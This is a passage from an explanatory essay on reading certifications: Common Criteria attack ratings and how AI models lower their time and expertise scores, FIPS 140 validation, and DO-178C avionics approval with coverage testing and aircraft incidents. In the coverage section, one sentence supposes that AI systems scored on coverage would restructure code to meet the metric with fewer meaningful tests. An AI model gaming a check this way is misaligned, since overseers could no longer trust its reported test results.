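In that time the evaluators must consider at least nine kinds of attack, from cutting connections inside the chip to interfering with its random numbers, though they don't have to carry out every one. The Titan researchers spent more than four months on a single attack. They received their first sample in September 2018 and extracted the key from a Titan in July 2020. A laboratory should be faster, since it has the design documents and source code, and may have special samples. It can also stop partway through an attack and estimate how long the rest would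 take. Even so, three months for nine kinds of attack leaves little time for an unfamiliar one.

A pass at AVA_VAN.5 therefore means that a laboratory spent roughly this much effort on testing and found no attack worth fewer than 31 points. The true difficulty of attacking a product is the lowest score among all possible attacks, including those the laboratory missed. If the laboratory scored its own attacks correctly, its result is an upper limit on that difficulty, and further searching can only lower it. This has happened at the top grade, where researchers later found the flaws EUCLEAK and ROCA.

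### If skill and time become cheap

Time and expertise account for 20 of the Titan attack's 27 points. If either becomes easier to get, the rating falls even though the chip is unchanged.

The ratings of software attacks depend even more on time and expertise. Suppose several experts spend more than four months finding a flaw in an internet-connected device, using ordinary computers and public information, and then write a script that anyone can run in a few minutes. For finding the attack, ENISA's tables give 6 points for time, 7 for expertise and 1 for equipment. For repeating it, they give 2 points for equipment. The total is 16, just enough to reach the basic level, and 13 of those points come from time and expertise.

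ENISA did not design its tables for software-only products, but people use them more widely because there are few established alternatives. O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs an industry group working on attack ratings, makes this complaint in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*. One of his examples is an attack on the protected area of Qualcomm chips in Android phones, which combined four vulnerabilities. Finding each vulnerability earned only 6 to 8 points. Evaluators rate the whole attack path rather than adding up its steps, so a long chain may score little more than a single flaw.

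By 2026 there was good evidence that AI systems had made some of this skill easier to obtain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a vulnerability from writing an exploit for it, and the evidence is stronger for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

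It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use its models, so part of the increase may come from more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library that people had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. That would be a problem for a rating that assumes such skill is rare.

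Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to the models, reported doing a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. If finding a particular attack sped up by the same factor, the time needed would drop from more than four months to less than one, but the attack's score in ENISA's table would fall by only three points. The score would fall by another five if an AI system let one proficient person do work that used to need experts in several fields. Together, these changes would reduce the score for the finding stage of the Titan attack from 27 to 19, which is rated basic.

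Epoch AI's evidence includes no attack like this on a chip. The benchmarks involve software, and an AI system still needs someone to obtain the device, open it and place a probe correctly. Skilled people also remain useful for software attacks. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still had to direct the models and check their results. An attacker with such a model should probably not count as a layman, but "experts in several fields" seems too high a rating for many software attacks.

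An AI model might also count as equipment, because ENISA includes online services in that category. A model that anyone can rent would presumably be standard equipment, worth three points in total. A vendor might argue for more if the attack needed a model with restricted access, but that argument may not hold for long. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies as an admission that governments can no longer keep these capabilities from malicious actors.

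The ratings could go out of date quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the February rate, capabilities would double more than twelve times during the five-year life of an EUCC certificate. The trend can't be reliably extrapolated that far, but a judgment about attackers' skill made in the first year is unlikely to still be right when the certificate expires.

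Certification bodies can respond in part. They can declare an attack technique mature, after which developing it no longer earns points for time or expertise, and ENISA expects to revise its tables as tools improve. In May 2026, O'Donoghue's group listed AI agents as a new topic under the time factor. Laboratories can use the same AI systems, which should help them find more flaws in their three months, but it is hard to say whether that will make up for what attackers gain.

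A buyer can ask the vendor how many points each factor contributed to a rating, then subtract those for time and expertise. The Titan attack has 7 points left, all for equipment, and needs physical access to the device. The software attack in the earlier example has 3 left. Ratings for chips that an attacker must hold and measure should therefore last longer than ratings for software that an attacker can reach over a network. Anyone who uses an attack budget to score AI security work will also have to specify which AI tools the attacker has.

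## Reading a FIPS 140 validation

FIPS 140 applies only to cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs it or creates keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security have run the validation program together since 1995. In April 2026, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page showed more than 1,000 active modules, out of over 5,000 validated since the program began.

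US federal agencies that need cryptography must use a validated module. NIST regards data encrypted by any other module as "unprotected plaintext". This is a procurement rule, since an unvalidated copy of the same code encrypts just as well.

A FIPS 140 validation covers only what lies inside the module's boundary. When a password manager uses a validated encryption library, for example, the validation covers the library but not the code that controls what to encrypt and where to save it. If that code leaves an unencrypted copy on the disk, the passwords are exposed even though the library worked correctly.

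### From algorithm tests to government review

As under Common Criteria, the vendor hires an accredited laboratory, but the laboratory has less freedom in what it examines. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) explains that the test standard consists of assertions, which are statements that must be true of the module. For each assertion, the standard lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the checks the tester must make.

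The first step is to test the algorithms. A NIST server sends inputs to the laboratory, the module processes them, and the server compares the results with known correct answers. For the standard cipher AES, a simple test case is a key and a 16-byte block to encrypt. The exchange runs automatically over the Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP).

Algorithm tests cannot show whether an attacker could guess the keys, so the entropy assessment examines the physical noise the module uses to make random numbers. The measure is min-entropy, −log₂(p), where p is the probability of the most likely value. If a source produces 8-bit samples and its most common value appears one time in 16, each sample has only 4 bits of min-entropy. The module then needs at least 64 samples for a 256-bit key.

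The laboratory submits raw data from the entropy source and a report explaining how the source works. NIST's software analyzes the data, and two reviewers read the report. The reviewers need the report because statistical tests can't distinguish real noise from a good imitation. For example, a program that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under a fixed key produces data that looks random, but anyone who knows the key can predict all of it.

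The laboratory then checks that the module tests itself. The module must confirm that nobody has altered its code and run each algorithm on a stored example before using it. If a self-test fails, the module must stop. These tests help detect damaged chips and corrupted files, although in one YubiKey series they left predictable data where there should have been random numbers.

The module also needs a way to destroy keys, known as zeroization. At the lowest level the operator can do this by reformatting a hard drive, while higher levels require the module to erase its own unprotected keys.

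The tester also goes through the vendor's design documents and source code, assertion by assertion. For zeroization, the tester finds the code that erases a key and checks that it does so. A tester may notice other mistakes, but FIPS 140 has no counterpart to AVA_VAN, under which the evaluator looks for any way to break in.

The laboratory tests the physical protection of hardware. NIST's suggested tools include utility knives, a rotary tool, dentist's picks, a hammer, chisels, a heat gun and spray coolant. The laboratory may choose others, but the list suggests that the tests assume an attacker who tries to open the case.

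Finally, reviewers from the two governments read the laboratory's report but, as under Common Criteria, do not repeat the tests. They send comments and the laboratory answers them, in several rounds if necessary, until the reviewers are satisfied and publish the validation.

### The four levels

FIPS 140 has four security levels. According to the Federal Register (2019), the levels were meant to suit data ranging from routine administrative records to information that protects lives, and places ranging from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. The table gives the main differences between the levels.

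| Level | Physical protection | Who can operate the module | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial components; none for software | No login required | Software library |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Users log in to a role, such as administrator | Network appliance |
| 3 | Strong enclosure; opening a cover erases unprotected keys | Users log in as individuals | Device that stores a company's keys |
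| 4 | Detects intrusion from any direction and reacts to abnormal voltage or temperature | Individuals log in with more than one kind of proof | Device in an unguarded place |

Unlike an EAL, a FIPS 140 level mainly describes protections that the product must have, most of which concern physical access and logins. The algorithm tests are the same at every level, so validation at level 4 is no better evidence that a device calculates AES correctly than validation at level 1 is for a library.

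Level 1 also doesn't mean that the software is poor. A software module on an ordinary operating system cannot get an overall level above 2, however well its developers wrote it. A buyer choosing a library should therefore pay more attention to its version and caveats than to its level.

The standard divides its requirements into eleven areas, including self-tests and "life-cycle assurance" (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*), which covers how the vendor develops and maintains the module. A module receives a level in each area that applies to it, and its overall level is the lowest of these. A device with excellent physical protection and weak logins can therefore be level 2 overall, so the buyer should look at the individual levels too.

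### Reading certificate 5581

The Go Cryptographic Module is a library for programs written in the Go language. These are the main entries for certificate 5581 in the online records of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*.

| Field | Entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and status | FIPS 140-3, active | Agencies may use the module in new systems |
| Sunset date | November 12, 2031 | The validation becomes historical then, unless it is extended |
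| Overall level | 1 | The lowest of the four levels |
| Module type | Software | The computer it runs on provides any physical protection |
| Exceptions | Physical security and non-invasive security: N/A | No evidence about tampering, or about attacks that measure time, power use or radiation |
| Approved algorithms | AES-GCM and others, with the number A8028 | The number leads to the record of the algorithm tests |

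The description on the record comes from the vendor. NIST hasn't checked it.

A buyer should compare the version number first, because the product's name alone doesn't identify the certificate. An older certificate, 5247, covers version 1.0.0 of the same Go module, according to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026). A vendor who says only that its product uses "the validated Go module" has not identified the version or the certificate.

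The buyer should then check which platforms the laboratory tested the module on. These are in the record and in the security policy, a public document that also explains how to set up and operate the module. Hurst (2026) warns in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that running the same library on another kernel or container base takes it outside the tested configuration. In some cases, NIST's rules let a vendor or user affirm that the module still works properly on a new platform, but this affirmation is not a laboratory result.

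Janovsky (2024), in *Insights from Automated Large-Scale Analysis of FIPS 140 Certificates*, shows that a security policy can also help people find flaws, such as an unsafe configuration of X9.31, an older type of random number generator. However, the policies are PDF files without a consistent structure, so it is hard to search thousands of them automatically. Janovsky recommends a machine-readable format.

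The caveats need the most care, and NIST's *Caveats* page explains the standard ones. Certificate 5581 has two. The first, "When operated in approved mode", means the module can also run in a mode the validation does not cover. The security policy explains which settings and functions belong to approved mode. This caveat may matter a great deal in practice. A sales engineer told 808bits that over 90% of customers who bought FIPS-enabled hardware security modules, which store companies' keys, ran them with FIPS mode off. This is one person's account of one vendor, so the figure may not be typical.

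The second caveat, "No assurance of minimum security", applies to keys and similar secrets that come from outside the module. If a program gives the module a key that an attacker can guess, the module will encrypt with it correctly, but the data will still be unsafe.

Three others deserve attention when they appear:

- "No assurance of the minimum strength of generated SSPs" concerns keys that the module creates itself. SSP stands for sensitive security parameter. The randomness comes from outside the boundary, and nobody in the validation program has assessed it.
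- "Strengths are modified by available entropy" means that a key may be easier to guess than its length suggests. A 256-bit key could have only 112 bits of entropy. Trying 2^112 possibilities is still out of reach, but it is far fewer than 2^256.
- "Interim validation" means that the government reviewers checked the laboratory's report only for completeness. Such a validation lasts two years instead of five.

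### What NIST says it assures

NIST writes on its *Validated Modules* page that FIPS 140 certificates "indicate conformance to the security requirements in that standard". It adds that the standard has no requirements about a module's supply chain, so nobody assesses the supplier's ownership, reputation or reliability during validation. The validation therefore doesn't help a buyer who worries that a hostile government controls the supplier.

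NIST says in its answers to common questions that there is "no assurance that a product is correctly utilizing" a validated module it contains, and that the vendor can't call the product validated. The vendor may use the phrase "FIPS 140-3 Inside". Calling a product "compliant" is an even weaker claim, because NIST defines the word as the vendor's own belief that the product meets the requirements.

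NIST recommends asking the vendor for a signed letter that gives the certificate number and confirms that the validated module provides all the cryptography in the product. The word "all" matters because, as Hurst points out, a single program can contain several copies of the OpenSSL library, with one protecting network connections and another encrypting stored files. A vendor could truthfully advertise a validated copy while an unvalidated one performs most of the product's cryptography.

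### The limits of sampled answers

The algorithm tests are unusual in security certification because one can calculate d, the chance of finding an existing flaw, for particular kinds of mistake. For some mistakes d is close to 1. AES repeatedly looks up values in a table of 256 entries, with 160 lookups for each block when the key has 128 bits. Suppose one entry is wrong. If the lookups are roughly random, the chance that a block uses that entry is

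1 − (255/256)^160 ≈ 0.47

Testing ten random blocks would reveal the mistake about 99.8% of the time. If a reader initially put the chance of such an error at 30%, passing all ten tests would reduce that estimate to under 0.1%.

Now suppose the mistake appears for only one input in 2^32, which is about 4.3 billion. The chance that 10,000 random tests find it is

1 − (1 − 1/2^32)^10,000 ≈ 10,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.0000023

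The tests have about a 2 in a million chance of finding the mistake, so a pass barely changes the reader's 30% estimate. Finding it with even odds would take about 3 billion random tests.

Mistakes of this kind occur naturally in arithmetic. Public-key cryptography uses numbers hundreds or thousands of bits long, which a program may store in 32-bit pieces. When it adds two such numbers, a carry from one piece usually stops at the next. It continues only if the next piece is all ones, which happens about once in 2^32 random cases, and a programmer can easily forget to handle that case. With 64-bit pieces the odds are one in 2^64, and a machine trying a billion inputs a second would need about 400 years for an even chance of finding the mistake.

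The bug's rarity doesn't protect users from an attacker who knows about it. In some protocols the attacker can choose the input and trigger the bug every time.

Testers can also choose their inputs, and several kinds of test do this:

- Fixed known-answer tests use patterns such as a block with a single one followed by zeros, then two ones, and so on. They aim at particular table entries and bit positions.
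- Large-data tests give a hash function, which reduces a message to a short fingerprint, several gigabytes of input. A counter that holds only 32 bits overflows at 2^32 bytes, and short messages would never reveal that.
- Monte Carlo tests use each result to form the next input, so one error spoils everything that follows. For AES they perform 100,000 encryptions. Against a one-in-2^32 mistake, that raises the chance of detection only to about 23 in a million.
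- Project Wycheproof, a public collection that Google engineers started, includes extreme values and malformed signatures that have caused trouble in other libraries. It isn't part of FIPS 140, but developers can run it as well.

Targeted tests are very effective at finding mistakes that somebody has anticipated, but other mistakes still turn up only by luck. For example, a few numbers with long runs of ones can expose a carry bug that billions of random inputs might miss.

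Comparing answers also can't detect a flaw that leaves the answers unchanged. Suppose a module checks a 16-byte authentication tag, which proves that nobody has altered a message. It compares the tag one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. It accepts every correct tag and rejects every false one, so it passes. But a tag whose first byte is right takes slightly longer to reject, and an attacker who can measure the difference can work out the tag byte by byte. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, though the attacker may have to repeat each one to measure it reliably. Guessing the whole tag at once could take 2^128 guesses.

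The Titan key's chip also leaked secrets while producing correct signatures. FIPS 140-3 has an area for such non-invasive attacks, but certificate 5581 marks it as not applicable, so the validation is not evidence that the Go developers protected their library against timing attacks, though they may well have done so.

The tests also can't find a weakness in the algorithm itself, so correct implementations of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator with a suspected backdoor, could pass.

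### The case for the scheme

Even so, the scheme prevents a failure that used to be common. A vendor can't validate a secret cipher of its own invention, because the algorithms have to come from NIST's approved list. Cryptographers have usually spent years trying to break those algorithms, while a home-made cipher may have had no serious examination. 808bits, which otherwise criticizes how people use the certificates, credits the program with killing off "a generation of snake-oil crypto" and considers validation a sensible minimum for buyers. It gives no figures, but the argument is convincing because most buyers can't tell a good cipher from a bad one.

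The scheme also reduces duplicated work. Before it existed, each government office had to assess encryption products itself, without standard requirements, and vendors had to support every assessment.

The best feature of FIPS 140 validation is probably its automated testing. Once the server and the module can communicate, another round of tests takes little more than computer time. NIST also runs a demonstration server, so developers can find mistakes before they pay for a validation. The tests work equally well on code written by people or AI systems, and the table example shows how much a few tests can reveal. Automated testing works here because the specification gives exactly one right answer for each input, whereas nobody has such a list of answers for most software.

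One drawback of validation is that regulated buyers have to wait for new algorithms. In December 2026 Hurst counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records, of which only 23 covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Web browsers were already using quantum-resistant algorithms. OpenSSL had released both ML-KEM and ML-DSA in April 2025, about 19 months before its validation.

### The end of FIPS 140-2

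FIPS 140-1, the first version of the standard, appeared in 1994, and FIPS 140-2 replaced it in 2001. FIPS 140-3 took effect in September 2019, and laboratories could submit modules for it from September 2020. Instead of listing the requirements itself, FIPS 140-3 refers to two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for the tests. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes few major technical changes, so a FIPS 140-2 module is not necessarily much weaker than a FIPS 140-3 module. ISO charges for its standards, while FIPS 140-2 was free. Seven of the 17 organizations and individuals who commented on the plan in 2015 worried that researchers and small organizations would struggle to get copies.

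*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to NIST's historical list on September 21, 2026. Federal agencies should not put historical modules into new systems. After judging the risk themselves, they may keep using these modules in existing systems and buy more for those systems. NIST may revoke a validation after somebody finds false information in the application or a security flaw, and agencies may then no longer use the module at all.

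The modules' code, including any flaws in it, did not change on September 21. Historical status means that a validation has expired or that the rules have changed. A buyer has to check separately whether the module has a known vulnerability.

Many vendors did not have a replacement ready. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US program that authorizes cloud services for government use, counted 285 FIPS 140-3 modules under review and 234 in laboratories, compared with 614 that had finished. It let cloud providers without a validated replacement either keep the historical module or move to a new one still awaiting validation. FedRAMP wants either choice recorded as an open vulnerability, even if nobody knows of a flaw an attacker could use.

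## Reading an avionics software approval

Aviation authorities approve software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment, and the manufacturer keeps most of the evidence. An airline cannot look up avionics software in a public register, as a buyer can with a FIPS 140 module. A supplier that advertises a "DO-178C certified" operating system usually means that it can supply documents for an aircraft maker to use in its own application for approval.

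DO-178C describes the evidence that authorities expect. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, finished it in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to show that software meets the safety regulations. Other ways are allowed, but almost everyone uses DO-178C.

### From the hazard to the level

For each aircraft function, engineers first ask what would happen if it failed or acted when it shouldn't. The worst plausible effect determines the design assurance level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

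| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Checked independently | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that struggles to fly | 69 | 18 | Every decision goes both ways |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement runs |
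| D | Minor: slight extra work or inconvenience | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

An objective is something the developer must show, for example that test cases exist for every requirement. A check is independent if the person who verifies a piece of work did not write it. Level A adds only two objectives to those of level B, the strictest form of structural coverage and a check on machine code that the compiler added. The levels differ more in independence, which level A requires for 30 objectives and level B for 18. At level D, the developer tests the software against its general requirements but does not have to test the detailed design or measure coverage.

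Like an EAL, the level mostly grades the evidence. However, a firewall vendor can choose a low EAL to save money, while an aircraft maker can't choose level D for its flight controls. The hazard analysis is therefore very important, because underestimating a hazard lowers the requirements for all the work that follows.

The authority's engineers, or people it delegates the work to, audit the project at several stages. At the end, the developer summarizes its work and lists the known problems it has not fixed. An approved program can therefore contain known bugs, if the developer has shown they are acceptable. An aircraft maker buying a component should ask for that list, along with the level, the exact version and the computer on which the supplier tested it.

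### One requirement from the aircraft to the test

Ground spoilers are panels on the wing that rise after touchdown to reduce lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. If they rose in flight, the aircraft could crash, so suppose the engineers assign the software to level A. A simplified requirement would develop like this:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The spoilers deploy automatically after touchdown |
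| High-level software requirement | The software commands deployment if the crew has armed the spoilers and either main wheel carries weight |
| Low-level requirement | Deploy exactly when A and (B or C) is true, where A = armed, B = weight on the left wheel, C = weight on the right wheel |
| Source code | `deploy := armed and (left_wheel or right_wheel)` |
| One test | Armed, weight on the left wheel only; the expected result is "deploy" |

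The developer records a link, called a trace, between each stage and the next. Engineers can follow the traces down the table to find requirements that nobody has implemented or tested, or up to find code that isn't linked to any requirement, such as a debugging command that a programmer forgot to remove. Upward tracing also helps with security, because a hidden function would have no requirement above it.

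At level A the developer also has to account for machine code that doesn't correspond to any source code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) cites an estimate that tests which run every source statement may run 75% or less of the resulting machine-code statements.

### Four tests out of eight

Structural coverage measures how much of the code's logic the tests have exercised. A tool can calculate it automatically, which makes it an attractive check on code written by an AI system. Under DO-178C, though, the tests must come from the requirements. If some code has not run during testing, the developer must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there. A developer who instead writes a test to match the code may copy a mistake into the expected result.

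Statement coverage, the weakest measure, misses many errors. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example in which one test runs every statement but would give the same result if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome of the decision by itself.

The spoiler decision, A and (B or C), has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations. Four are enough for MC/DC:

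| Test | A: armed | B: left wheel | C: right wheel | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True |
| 2 | False | True | False | False |
| 3 | True | False | False | False |
| 4 | True | False | True | True |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A has an effect. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2^n.

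For decisions with many conditions, MC/DC can require far fewer tests than trying every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in level A software from five airborne systems. Two of the expressions had 36 or more conditions. Trying all the combinations of 36 conditions at 100 tests per second would take almost 22 years, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. About 81% of the expressions had only one condition, and for those MC/DC requires nothing beyond the decision coverage of level B. NASA advises its own engineers to rewrite requirements that combine several conditions, where possible.

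MC/DC can also miss a simple mistake. Suppose the programmer puts the parentheses in the wrong place and writes (A and B) or C. The wrong code gives the expected answer in all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it. But the spoilers would deploy whenever the right wheel sensor reports weight, even if the crew had not armed them. Replacing test 2 with "not armed, right wheel only" would expose the mistake. That set also achieves full MC/DC, so the coverage score doesn't show which set is better.

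A programmer can reduce the number of tests required by rewriting the code. If one line calculates `on_ground := left_wheel or right_wheel` and the next calculates `deploy := armed and on_ground`, three tests can give full MC/DC on each line, but none of them has to check that armed spoilers deploy when only the right wheel carries weight. Developers or AI systems scored on coverage are likely to find such shortcuts.

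### The Boeing 787 and day 248

Coverage measures whether code has run, but some flaws appear only after it has run for a long time. In 2015, the FAA published a directive in the Federal Register about the Boeing 787's generator control units, which manage the aircraft's electrical power. A software counter in each unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into failsafe mode. If the crew had switched on all four main units at the same time, they would stop together and the aircraft would lose its alternating-current power, even in flight.

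The directive does not give the counter's size, but a signed 32-bit count of hundredths of a second fits. Such a counter can reach 2^31 − 1, so it overflows after

2^31 / (100 × 60 × 60 × 24) ≈ 248.55 days

The line that adds one to the counter contains no decision, so the first test that runs it covers it completely, but it would run correctly more than two billion times before failing. DO-178C also calls for tests of abnormal conditions, and a tester who thought to start the counter just below its maximum would have found the overflow almost immediately.

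Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing, after airlines were already flying the 787. The temporary remedy was to switch the power off at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 each time. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required corrected software, a change that affected 55 aircraft registered in the United States. Having four units did not prevent the problem, because they had the same flaw and could reach day 248 together.

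### Why software has no failure rate

Regulators usually interpret the rule for catastrophic failures as requiring fewer than one per billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate a failure rate for a pump because pumps wear out and many have already failed. Software fails when an input triggers a flaw that has been there from the start, not because it wears out. DO-178C therefore attaches no failure rate to its levels, so an engineer can't use a program's level A status to justify entering "one in a billion" in a calculation.

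Testing can't supply the number either, according to Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If each input has a small probability p of causing a failure, and the program receives K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is approximately

1 − e^(−Kpt)

For a system that may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, this gives an average time to failure of about 10^10 hours. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait:

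| Copies under test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate. Even if no failures occur, a tester needs about 4.6 billion hours of testing to be 99% confident that the rate is below one per billion hours. On one machine, that would take more than 500,000 years.

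Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from the bugs that testers had already removed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Cheap computing has weakened this argument somewhat. Running a million simulated copies would reduce the expected wait to just over a year. But the simulation would have to reproduce the inputs of real flights in the right proportions, including rare combinations of faults, and it would need a way to check whether each answer was right. An error in either could easily be larger than one in a billion.

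Programs that receive few inputs are easier to test. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 1.3 years of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This doesn't help much with flight controls, which typically process ten or more inputs a second. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

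### Proof in place of some tests

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, lets a developer use mathematical proof instead of some reviews and tests. A proof of the spoiler logic would cover all eight combinations and expose the misplaced parentheses. A tool that checks arithmetic for overflow would also flag a counter with no upper limit, without running the software for 248 days.

The developer has to justify the method and its assumptions. The method must be sound, which means it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Where proof replaces the tests that would have produced a coverage figure, the developer must provide other evidence that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended.

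Some tests on the real computer are still necessary because a proof covers only what the developer has modeled, as with seL4. A proof about source code may leave out the compiler and the processor.

### Faults and attackers

DO-178C covers developer mistakes and abnormal conditions such as a broken sensor, but not deliberate attempts to cause a failure. A flaw that almost never appears in normal use may still be easy for an attacker to trigger, as with the rare arithmetic bugs in cryptography.

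DO-326A and its European equivalent, ED-202A, also cover deliberate attacks. The aircraft maker identifies which systems outsiders could reach, works out how an attack on them could endanger the flight, and adds protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. DO-356A provides methods for this work, and DO-355A covers security while the aircraft is in service. A buyer worried about attacks should ask for evidence of this work, because level A does not provide it.

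The collision-avoidance system TCAS II shows why the distinction matters. It uses radio signals to detect nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency published an advisory, CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, on two vulnerabilities in the TCAS II standard itself:

- An attacker with suitable radio equipment can send false positions, which make nonexistent aircraft appear on the pilots' display and may trigger an instruction to climb or descend. There was no mitigation.
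- An attacker who imitates a ground station can switch off those instructions on aircraft with older transponders. Airlines can prevent this with a newer transponder or the successor system, ACAS X.

CISA considered attacks outside a laboratory unlikely because they require very specific conditions, and it knew of no attempts. But a developer could implement the standard perfectly, meet all 71 objectives and still deliver a system with both vulnerabilities. The system accepts radio messages that anyone in range can imitate, and checking the code against the standard can't reveal this flaw because it is in the standard itself.

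### The Airbus A320 recall

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down during cruise without a command from the pilots, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, the movement lasted four to five seconds. It probably happened while control was passing between two of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers, which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll.

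Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix, which airlines had to apply before the next passenger flight. Apparently, fewer aircraft needed work. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US-registered aircraft and estimates that about 550 of them may require a change.

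ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* describes the fix for many aircraft as essentially the reversal of a recent software update, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. The newer approved version had turned out to be less safe than the one it replaced.

The cause is less certain. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European aviation regulator, calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. Hepher (2025), in *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*, reports that Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question. If Airbus is right about radiation, the trigger was a change in stored data rather than an unusual command. Even with full MC/DC, tests on healthy hardware would not necessarily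 reveal how the program handles corrupted data.

### When the requirement is wrong

The Boeing 737 MAX is a clear example of software that could meet its requirements and still be dangerous. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

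The requirements for MCAS allowed it to act on one sensor and to act again after the pilots had corrected it. Investigators did not attribute the crashes to a programmer's failure to follow those requirements. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem quickly. Boeing later changed the requirements so that MCAS compares both sensors and can act less often. More thorough tests against the old requirements would not have helped.

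The spoiler example has a similar weakness. Pilots arm the spoilers before landing, so under this requirement a false signal from one wheel could deploy them in the air. The code is correct, all four tests pass and coverage is complete. Engineers can catch the error only by asking at the system level what happens if a sensor fails, so real designs have further safeguards.

### How much credit the process deserves

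Even so, airliner software has a very good safety record. No fatal airliner accident is publicly known to have resulted from code that failed to implement its requirements. Serious software-related incidents have mostly involved flaws in the requirements or the system's design. In 2008, for example, a Qantas A330 pitched down twice, injuring 119 people. Australian investigators traced this to a limitation in the method for filtering bad sensor data, and knew of no other such case in over 28 million flight hours.

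Mistakes in making code match its requirements rarely cause accidents. Defenders of DO-178C can point out that one would expect this if the process worked, since it concentrates on preventing those mistakes. It is also easy to see how independent checks and tracing could prevent errors, since they make it hard for one person's misunderstanding to pass unnoticed.

But almost all modern airliner software goes through this process, so there is no good comparison group. Aircraft also have backup systems and pilots who can take over, and engineers reuse designs with long service histories. When somebody finds a serious flaw, regulators can order every operator to fix it, as they did with the 787 and the A320. Any of these could explain much of the record. The measurements don't settle the question either. Hayhurst and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had found an objective test measure of software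 quality, and that this was one reason for relying on coverage.

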